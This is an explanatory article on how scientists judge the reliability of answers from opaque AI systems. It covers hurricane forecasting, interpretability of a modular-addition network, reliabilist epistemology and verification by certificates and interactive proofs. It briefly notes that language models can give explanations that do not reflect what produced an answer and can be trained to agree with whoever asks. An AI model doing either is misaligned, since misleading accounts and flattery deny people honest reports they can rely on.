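# How scientists judge the reliability of answers from AI systems with non-human reasoning

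## What non-human reasoning is and why it strains ordinary trust

Non-human reasoning reaches answers by steps, features or amounts of search that people do not use and may not be able to follow. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work this way now supply answers in fields as different as weather forecasting and pure mathematics. Scientists have to decide which of those answers to rely on, which is difficult when nobody can follow how a system reached an answer and it matters whether the answer is right.

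In October 2025, a week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, forecasters' computer models disagreed about where the storm would go. According to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), a new model from Google DeepMind correctly predicted both the track and the Category 5 strength. The storm came ashore with winds of 185 miles an hour and killed dozens of people. Older models solve equations for the movement of wind, moisture and heat, whereas DeepMind's learned patterns from records of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, judged it the best guidance of the season but still called such models "something like a black box to a forecaster". One storm is weak evidence of a model's reliability, and Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, points out in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with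 NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the traditional models did better in other cases. In the week before landfall, forecasters could not yet know which forecast was right, and they could not inspect the reasons behind DeepMind's.

In November 2026, mathematicians faced a purer form of the problem with an AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked the proof, but Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people could not read it.

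### More search, other features

Machine reasoning can differ from human reasoning in the amount of search, the features it uses, its internal method and the pattern of its errors. A system can have one of these differences without the others.

Search is the mildest form of non-human reasoning, because the system may only be doing far more of what a person would do. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built on Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers checked those items by hand and found no single cause. The model seemed better at producing candidate words and choosing among them. A person who sees the winning word can often tell that it fits, so the extra search does little harm to trust.

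Features, the properties of the data that a system responds to, are more troublesome. Franklin says that the hurricane models find past patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own". Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, explain why nobody can look the patterns up. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, typically millions of numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. None of them explicitly stands for a physical quantity such as pressure. Their example of how far the features can differ from human ones is a photograph of a panda. If a few well-chosen pixels are changed, a network may label it a gibbon, a weakness that human vision does not share.

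### A network that adds with waves

An unfamiliar internal method is harder to picture because people rarely see one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one found inside a very small network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine is two. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and became almost perfectly accurate on the rest, but it used a very different method.

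On their account it turns each number into an angle, combines the two angles with trigonometric identities, and compares the result with every possible answer. The procedure is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and leaves a remainder of 2. Each number gets an angle of 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees times itself, so 5 becomes A = 257.1° and 4 becomes B = 205.7°. The identities then give:

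cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B ≈ 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B ≈ 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. Nobody had to subtract 7, since a full turn of the circle brings an angle back to where it started. To read off the answer, the network scores each candidate, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C), which another identity builds from the values it already has. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. With a single wave the neighbours 1 and 3 still score 0.62, which is rather close, so the network adds the scores from other waves that go round the circle faster:

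| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one turn | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wave with two turns | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The real network used five waves. Its performance dropped markedly when the researchers deleted any one of them and improved slightly when they deleted all the other frequencies.

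People eventually decoded this correct but strange method, though part of their account has since been disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks of this sort all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then disputed the middle step in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In the networks they examined, the first layer after the attention stage adds the waves for the two numbers together instead of multiplying them as the identities require. This revision does not affect the findings about the circle and the waves. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and it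 covered only one tiny network on one task. Nobody had reason to doubt the network's sums during the dispute, because anyone can check all 12,769 of them.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Most answers in science can't be checked against a complete list, so it matters what the mistakes look like. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes a 2025 complaint by the mathematician that flawed AI proofs look perfect on the surface but contain errors that are hard to spot and turn out to be stupid: "No human would have actually made that mistake." AI systems have improved a great deal since, but they still differ from people at least in which problems are hard for them. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%), while models did best on the mathematical and algorithmic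 questions (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%). Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. However, the test's makers wrote the questions to make models fail, which alone could explain why the two orders differ.

Other measurements show more overlap between human and machine errors. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares model errors with those of a national cohort of students. Some models failed more often on questions the students found harder. This link was much weaker for the strongest models with extended reasoning switched on, partly because a model that seldom fails has few failures to compare. In *The Shared Word*, too, models generally did better on the items that more people solved. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) shows that classifiers can tell human errors from machine errors on reasoning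 tasks, but less easily as the models get better. A scientist's sense of where a human author would slip therefore applies in part to AI systems, but it is hard to know beforehand how much.

Unfamiliar errors can even be an advantage. Hogsett values having AI forecasts alongside physics-based ones because the two go wrong in different ways, which gives forecasters a better idea of the full range of uncertainty.

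### How scientists rely on colleagues they cannot check

This problem is pressing because scientists could not do their work if they had to verify everything they used. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. No single person could have done the experiment, and many authors of such a paper do not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Mathematics has similar cases. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in Live Science, describes papers with 20 authors who each understand one part, and says it is fine that nobody understands the whole.

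Hardwig argues that a person B can have good reasons to believe something because B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B doesn't need to have A's evidence or even be able to understand it. Hardwig thinks this is rational, and often more rational than working the matter out alone and badly. But B does need grounds for thinking that A has done the necessary inquiry. B can consider A's training, ask other experts about A's reputation, and question A directly, although Hardwig warns that a layperson's questions expose only the more obvious frauds. Peers can also test each other's arguments and will find out bias or bad faith. Familiarity with human error is another ground for trust. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* makes the general point that people can largely predict one another because they share human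 experience.

These supports hold up unevenly for an AI system. Shared training is mostly absent. A colleague can infer roughly what someone with a doctorate in meteorology has studied, but a set of weights fitted to old weather records gives no comparable assurance. Questioning is also harder. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* recounts how two physics-based models disagreed about whether Hurricane Sandy would swerve into the US coast. Forecasters examined both and found that one represented the storm's spin better. A black box does not allow that kind of examination. A language model will give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

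Of the usual reasons for trusting a colleague, reputation carries over best to AI systems. The National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the new models before using them in operational decisions, and Franklin's season-long comparison provides a track record, much as a reference letter would. But AI systems change quickly, and last season's record may describe a version no longer in use. A human colleague also has something to lose by being careless, which is part of what separates trust from mere reliance. Finally, a referee who knows where mathematicians tend to cut corners reads those passages twice, but the errors in a machine's proof may be elsewhere.

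Hardwig insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, that evidence was spread among many people, but nobody has the hurricane model's reasons for a particular forecast. So the chain ends either with the machine, in which case someone has to explain what it means for a machine to have evidence, or with the people who tested it, who know about its past performance but not about this storm.

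### Opacity, discovery and justification

The condition is usually called epistemic opacity, a term from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys thought that most simulations were opaque in this stronger sense, because they run too fast and are too complex for any group of people to reproduce.

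Under this definition, a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The small adding network was opaque to everyone until researchers worked out how it operated, so it was never essentially opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that a program can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because the user lacks the technical training, in which case other people may understand it. They add that scientists have long trusted instruments such as microscopes without understanding how they work. Opacity alone therefore does not determine whether an answer deserves belief.

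Much depends on which elements count as "epistemically relevant", and the older distinction between discovery and justification helps here. Discovery is how someone reached an idea, and justification is the evidence that the idea is correct. Referees would not object to a theorem that came to a mathematician in a dream, provided the proof held. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that its model Claude had found while trying and failing to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Not knowing how Claude arrived at the idea does not weaken the case for it.

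The forecast for Hurricane Melissa came with no proof. Before landfall, much of the reason to believe it was evidence about the process that produced it, such as the model's record on earlier storms. In such cases, how an answer was found is hard to separate from the justification for believing it, so an opaque process makes the answer itself harder to justify.

Philosophers and scientists disagree about what should justify trust in an answer when people cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Computational reliabilists hold that an opaque program's output is justified when there is good evidence that the program usually gives correct results. Others would check each answer independently, with a proof checker or an experiment, regardless of its source. A more demanding view is that science also needs people who understand why the answers are correct. Some reply that this requirement is too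 narrow and that standards of evidence should depend less on what humans can follow.

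## The view that a tested record is enough

Computational reliabilism grew out of process reliabilism, a theory about ordinary human belief. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory usually meet this standard, but wishful thinking doesn't, even when the belief turns out to be true. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Someone who sees a chair in good light is justified in believing that a chair is there, even if they know nothing about optics or the brain.

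A single success proves little on this theory. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) borrow an example from Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso makes another good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable. By the same reasoning, they argue, a researcher is justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't need to follow the millions of steps in between, so the belief can be justified even if, as Humphreys points out, nobody can follow them.

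Durán and Formanek disagree with Goldman on one point. He requires only that a process be reliable, whereas they think scientists must also give reasons for believing that it is. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts by scattering households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however good the rest of the program is. Researchers therefore need reasons for calling a method reliable, and further reasons for trusting the tests they used to judge it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

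### Grounds for calling a program reliable

They offer four kinds of evidence. The strongest, in their view, is verification and validation. Verifying a program means checking that it carries out the intended mathematics correctly. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes an expensive failure to do this. An Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity, a 64-bit number, in a 16-bit format that can't hold values above 32,767. Researchers validate a program by comparing its results with the world. For instance, they can compare its predictions about the course of a disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it.

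Robustness analysis compares models that differ in structure. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into groups linked by travel and assumed that people within a group mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted it would reach 5–10% more of the population, which the researchers traced to the even mixing. So that assumption affects the predicted size of the epidemic but does not seem to affect its timing. Both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

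The third source is the history of past implementations. Engineers simulating a network may build one prototype as a ring and another as a star, keep whichever performs better, and add the result to a record of which designs work and which fail. This history also includes failures of finished systems. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software bugs led to overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism.

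The last source is the knowledge of experts, who choose a model's assumptions and know roughly where a sensible result should fall. The epidemic researchers expected a mismatch of about the size they found, so it did not alarm them. Durán and Formanek call expert knowledge a rather weak source for most simulations, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They give it more weight than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. Judging AI answers by whether they fall in an expected range has a drawback, because some of the most valuable answers are ones that no expert expected.

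The view is most persuasive when several of these sources agree. Forecasters had checked the DeepMind hurricane model against real storms and compared it with physics-based models, and experienced people had watched it through a season. Relying on the model seems no less rational than relying on a thermometer without knowing any physics.

### From simulations to machine learning

A simulation runs on equations that somebody wrote, whereas a neural network's weights come from training. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to such systems and sorts the evidence into three groups: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge in building the system, and the reception of its results through debate, replication and trials. He describes reliability as a propensity, meaning what the system would usually deliver over an appropriate range of cases. It is "not merely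 a matter of track record", though the record is evidence of it.

In his main example, all three kinds of evidence played a part. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system's search method had succeeded elsewhere, and it worked from a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. After the researchers published the suggestion, others objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, a particular danger for patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted this limit, and further laboratory tests supported the original idea.

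Many people would rather justify an output through transparency, by showing how the system's inner workings led to it. Durán thinks transparency cannot justify an output, and he argues from a notorious case. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure called the area under the curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" face above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán reads the score less strictly, as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

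Suppose someone looks inside the network and finds that it responds to the curve of the mouth. That explains why it labelled a man a criminal but gives no reason to believe that he is one. Durán considers it circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. The network lacks any connection with what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

Durán is right that explaining an output is different from supporting it. But his example is also a problem for reliabilists, because the network's test results were excellent and a reliabilist who looked only at those would have endorsed it. Transparency can also give people a reason to stop trusting a system. Durán mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Seeing what it responded to was enough to discredit it, even though testing it on more photographs of wolves in snow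 would have improved its score. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, also doubt that reliabilists can bypass transparency altogether. They argue that most users cannot assess a system for themselves and need independent certifiers, who need a "construction model" that lists the system's main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

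### Duede's objection

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But he denies that past success alone can justify this reliance, or that people's reasons for trusting instruments and experts also apply to deep learning.

He argues that deep learning's general success is no help, because nobody can count the failed attempts to train a model, and those failures would be little evidence about a particular model anyway. A specific model's test results are better evidence, but the test cases usually come from the same source as the training data. Training can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use (a problem known as underspecification), and the test cannot show which of them the scientist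 has.

Rare events make this worse, because many real quantities have "fat tails", meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than under the bell curve. Under the bell curve, a value falls more than five standard deviations from the average about once in 1.7 million draws. Under the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case that Duede mentions, a value falls more than five scale units from the centre about one time in eight. A large test set may therefore miss most of the unusual cases that a model will be used on, and because the model is opaque, scientists cannot work out in advance which ones it will get wrong.

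Duede next considers instruments, some of which depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a passing particle frees an electron in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on their telescopes without an adequate theory of optics, because the lenses bent light in the same way whether or not anyone understood how. A network's output, he says, comes from a mathematical function and has no such direct causal tie to the world. Other instruments, including simulations, depend on theory. Their users know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. With a network, people know the arithmetic but generally don't know what rule, if any, it implements.

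The justification for trusting experts doesn't carry over to neural networks, for a related reason. Duede agrees with Hardwig that an appeal to authority is sound only if someone has the evidence. He argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. He concludes that relying on deep learning needs a new kind of justification, and he looks for it in experiments on the models themselves, an approach he calls promising but immature.

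His objection to comparing networks with physical instruments seems the weakest part of his argument. A weather model learns from measurements of the atmosphere and starts each forecast from new ones, so the weather does affect the forecast, though indirectly. Early astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes largely by trying them out, and people can do the same with a network. The better reason for caution is that a lens behaves much the same from one night to the next, whereas a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Test results for a network therefore can't be extrapolated as far as those for a lens.

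His scepticism about finding overall rules inside networks is slightly less convincing now that researchers have worked out much of how the adding network operates, but that network is tiny. Computational reliabilists can accept most of what he says about past success alone, because they ask for other evidence too. They and their critics still disagree about whether that evidence is good enough when nobody knows what rule a network has learned.

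### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a different objection in a 2020 talk. He argued that some errors are so bad that people should stop calling a system reliable, even if the errors are too rare to affect its success rate. Durán illustrates this with a facial recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person. He takes the objection seriously, and *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* is his answer to it.

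Durán first suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If the error disappears, it was probably a random fault. If it comes back, it is systematic, and users should ask whether conditions have changed. A face recognition program tested on bare faces may fail on people in surgical masks, and Durán would suspend trust in it for masked faces but not for others. Sometimes the evidence of reliability was poor, as with the criminal faces, and users must adopt a better standard once one is available. Sometimes nobody thought of the relevant test. NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions, wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. Durán relies on scrutiny by the wider community to catch such cases.

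Rerunning the program is the weakest of these replies. Many networks give the same output every time for the same input, so a repeated error reveals little new, and a rocket launch cannot be repeated. The other replies are sensible, but they depend largely on people who know where the record applies. Durán concedes this when he calls his last remedy a partial return to a "human-centric epistemology".

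Statistics also limit what testing can rule out. A system that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. This limit matters most where errors do the most harm, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that the success rate needed to call a process reliable should rise with the stakes. They add that the process includes the user. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses looks again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

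### Which cases to count

The Ariane software had worked well on Ariane 4. Whether it was reliable depends on whether one counts only flights of that rocket or flights of any rocket that might carry it. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every version of reliabilism. People can describe the process behind any belief more or less broadly, and the success rate changes with the description. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* sets out the dilemma. If the description is so narrow that it covers only one belief, every true belief counts as justified and every false one as unjustified. If it is very broad, all the beliefs it covers are equally justified, however different they are.

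Suppose a model that classifies tumours from scans was right on 95% of 1,000 test cases. A new scan shows a rare type of tumour, and the model was right on only 60% of the 40 test cases of that type.

| Cases counted | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test scans | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Common types | 960 | 926 | 96.5% |
| The rare type | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| This scan alone | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% |

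The overall accuracy rate barely reveals the weakness. A model that is right in 95% of all cases could be right in only 60% of a group that makes up as much as one-eighth of them, provided that it got every other case right. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) give the same warning about teams of people and AI systems, whose good overall results can hide failures in particular subgroups.

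A doctor who knows that the tumour is of the rare type should use the 60% success rate for that type rather than the overall 95%. Narrowing the class further, for example to rare tumours in women over 70 scanned on an older machine, soon leaves too few cases to judge by. Even with 40 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, and with five the figure would be nearly useless. A workable rule is to use the narrowest class that differs in some way likely to affect the model's accuracy and still contains enough cases for a stable estimate. However, it is hard to know which differences affect the model. The age of the machine might be irrelevant to a human radiologist's reading but may affect a network's, and the network's users may never find out.

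The doctor may not know that the tumour is rare. On Goldman's original theory, ignorance does not make an unreliable process reliable, so whether the doctor's belief is justified depends on which process the theory picks out. Durán and Formanek also require reasons, and the doctor has one in the 95% figure, though it is a weaker reason than the doctor thinks. Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a method for fixing the range of cases over which to measure reliability. Durán mostly responds that a system may be only *locally* reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. "Locally reliable" is a fair description of such a system, but a hospital in a third country could not tell from it how well the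 system would work there.

The problem is especially awkward in mathematics. A model's record on competition problems, or on theorems that people had already proved, covers a broad class of problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would differ from most of that work in its length and novelty, which are the features most likely to affect the error rate, and hardly any other proofs are comparable in those respects.

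### Choosing between experts

People who cannot judge an answer for themselves have always had to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers choosing between competing AI systems a nearly identical problem. He calls the systems "pseudoexperts" because testimony, on most accounts, requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack.

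Arguments are much less useful for judging an AI system than for judging a human expert. Goldman thought that a novice who could not assess an argument might still notice which expert answered objections more quickly and smoothly. Language models answer smoothly even when they are wrong, so smoothness is a poor guide to their reliability, and a weather model produces no arguments.

Agreement between AI systems makes an answer more reliable only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right about 98.8% of the time. If one is effectively a copy of the other, an answer they agree on is still right only 90% of the time. Goldman held that experts who merely follow another expert's opinion add no weight to it. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this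 is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, models trained on overlapping data may well share mistakes, so a scientist who consults three of them should not count their answers as three separate votes without evidence that their errors differ.

Published test results and the independent certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt want could take the place of credentials such as a doctorate, provided that they cover the version in use. Scientists can also still look for evidence of bias, even though an AI system has no career to advance. Its developer has products to sell, and training can make a language model tend to agree with whoever is asking.

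Of the ways laypeople judge human experts, checking track records carries over best to AI, and in some ways it works better there. Goldman pointed out that laypeople can check some expert claims after the event. Someone who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day. An AI system can be tested on thousands of comparable predictions and given the same test again whenever a user has doubts, while few human experts have left that many predictions to check and none would agree to be retested so often. A novice with access to such results may know more about a model's past accuracy than patients usually know about their doctor's, but must still decide which results resemble the case at hand.

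## The view that answers should be checked without regard to their source

Someone who can check an answer doesn't have to judge where it came from. Suppose a stranger says that 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013. Finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 169 divisions, but checking them takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly as the number gets larger. For a number several hundred digits long, trying the primes in order would never finish in practice, whereas a computer can multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second. The product is the same whether the stranger used a clever method, made a lucky guess or stole the answer, and even if the stranger is a habitual liar.

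On this view, an opaque AI system is as good a source as any other, provided that checking its answer takes much less work than finding it. This also avoids the generality problem, because nobody has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. People still have to rely on the check, but when the check is multiplication, it is a short procedure that they understand completely and can repeat on any machine. Relying on it is much safer than relying on a network with billions of weights.

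### Freivalds's test

For many calculations, including matrix multiplication, the only obvious check is to do them again. Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers, and each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. For two grids with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a claimed product C with much less computation.

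The checker picks a random vector r (a column of n zeros and ones) and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is AB, the two always agree. The checker multiplies B by r first and then multiplies A by the result, so it never computes AB. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes at most n² multiplications, so the whole test takes at most 3n², or three million when n is 1,000. Faster methods of multiplying matrices narrow the gap between checking C and computing AB but do not close it.

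For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that someone claims a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. There are four vectors the checker might pick:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
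| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four vectors catch the error, and for any wrong C, at least half of the possible vectors will. Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. The difference between A(Br) and Cr is Dr, so the test misses the errors only if every entry of Dr is zero. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then s + d·rⱼ, where s is the contribution of all the other columns and doesn't depend on rⱼ. This entry is s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These differ by d, so they can't both be zero, and a random choice of rⱼ makes the entry zero at most half the time.

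If the checker picks k vectors independently, the chance that all of them miss an error is at most ½ × ½ × … × ½, or 1 in 2ᵏ. Twenty vectors bring it below one in a million. For n = 1,000, using them takes about 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion.

The argument holds no matter who or what produced C, as long as the source commits to C before learning r. A source that knew the checker would use (1, 0) could write anything in the second column.

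### Certificates

Many answers become easy to check when the source adds extra information, called a certificate. The two factors above certify that 1,022,117 is not prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a university can fit its exams into ten sessions without a clash, and a timetable that works is the certificate. A proof written in Lean is a certificate for a theorem.

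The definition does not cover "no" answers. If no timetable exists, there may be no short way to show it, so someone who is told that the task is impossible may have to trust the source.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the gap between solving and checking to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Scientists can use certificates without settling that question, as long as the check takes less work than the available methods of solution. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) sets roughly this standard, requiring a check to take less computation than any known way of computing the result. The total saving grows with the number of people who check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once,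 but every reader who wants to verify it has to repeat the work of checking.

### Questioning an untrusted source

When an answer has no certificate, further questions may expose a mistake. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which test a program's output on one input by running the same program on others. The checker almost always accepts the output if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always reports a bug if that output is wrong. A program whose output is accepted may still fail on other inputs. Blum and Kannan also wanted a checker to use less computation than solving the problem would, so that it could not simply be a second program with bugs of its own.

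Suppose a program reports that two networks of numbered points joined by lines differ, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. (If it reported that they match, the renumbering would be a certificate.) The checker flips a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and runs the program to see whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ and the program is correct, its answer always identifies the network that the checker chose. If the networks are the same, the renumbered copy gives no information about the coin flip, so the program can identify the chosen network only half the time. The chance that it does so in all of 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

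The questions would work just as well on a source far more powerful than any program. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has only polynomial time and random numbers. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) credits the definition to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and, in a similar form, to Babai. The definition has two conditions. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

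Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) states this theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the first class of problems and PSPACE is the second. These problems include working out who wins many two-player games of limited length, where a winning strategy has to cover every possible reply and may be far too long to write down. So by questioning a prover that it has no reason to trust, a verifier can check answers that it could not have computed in any reasonable time.

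The proof relies on the fact that different polynomials rarely agree. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the verifier picks one of a million points at random, the chance that they agree at that point is at most 1 in 100,000. In outline, the protocol turns the question into a claim about the sum of an enormous number of values of a polynomial in many variables. In each round, the prover supplies a polynomial in one variable to support its current claim, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. A prover with a false total has to supply a false polynomial, and the random number almost certainly leaves it with another false claim to support in the next round. When no variables remain, the verifier calculates the last value itself and finds the discrepancy.

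Such methods have practical uses. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results interactively. A model checker is a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated requirement. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), adding a second prover lets a verifier check even exponentially long computations. The verifier tests the two provers' answers against each other, much as police do when they question suspects about a crime.

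The theorem has conditions that matter in science. It assumes a prover that can do the original calculation, and there may be no real machine that can. It also assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes and a question that is completely defined in mathematical terms. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) examine questions that are not completely defined in this way. Checking a long legal contract, for instance, requires human judgement about every passage, and other tasks depend on an outside database. They cite a proof that interactive proofs cannot cover all computations of this kind. If the result depends on every consultation of the human or database being right, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work.

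Other researchers have responded by having two AI systems debate, which assumes that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues use a single AI system, the prover, in some cases. Spot checks are enough, for example, when a computation's result stays the same even if a small fraction of its consultations with people go wrong. In one of their protocols, which is secure against provers with realistic computing power, the number of spot checks depends on that fraction and not on the length of the computation. They suggest making tasks robust in this way by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered mistakes, but not with a mistake that most people make.

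### Models that prove their answers

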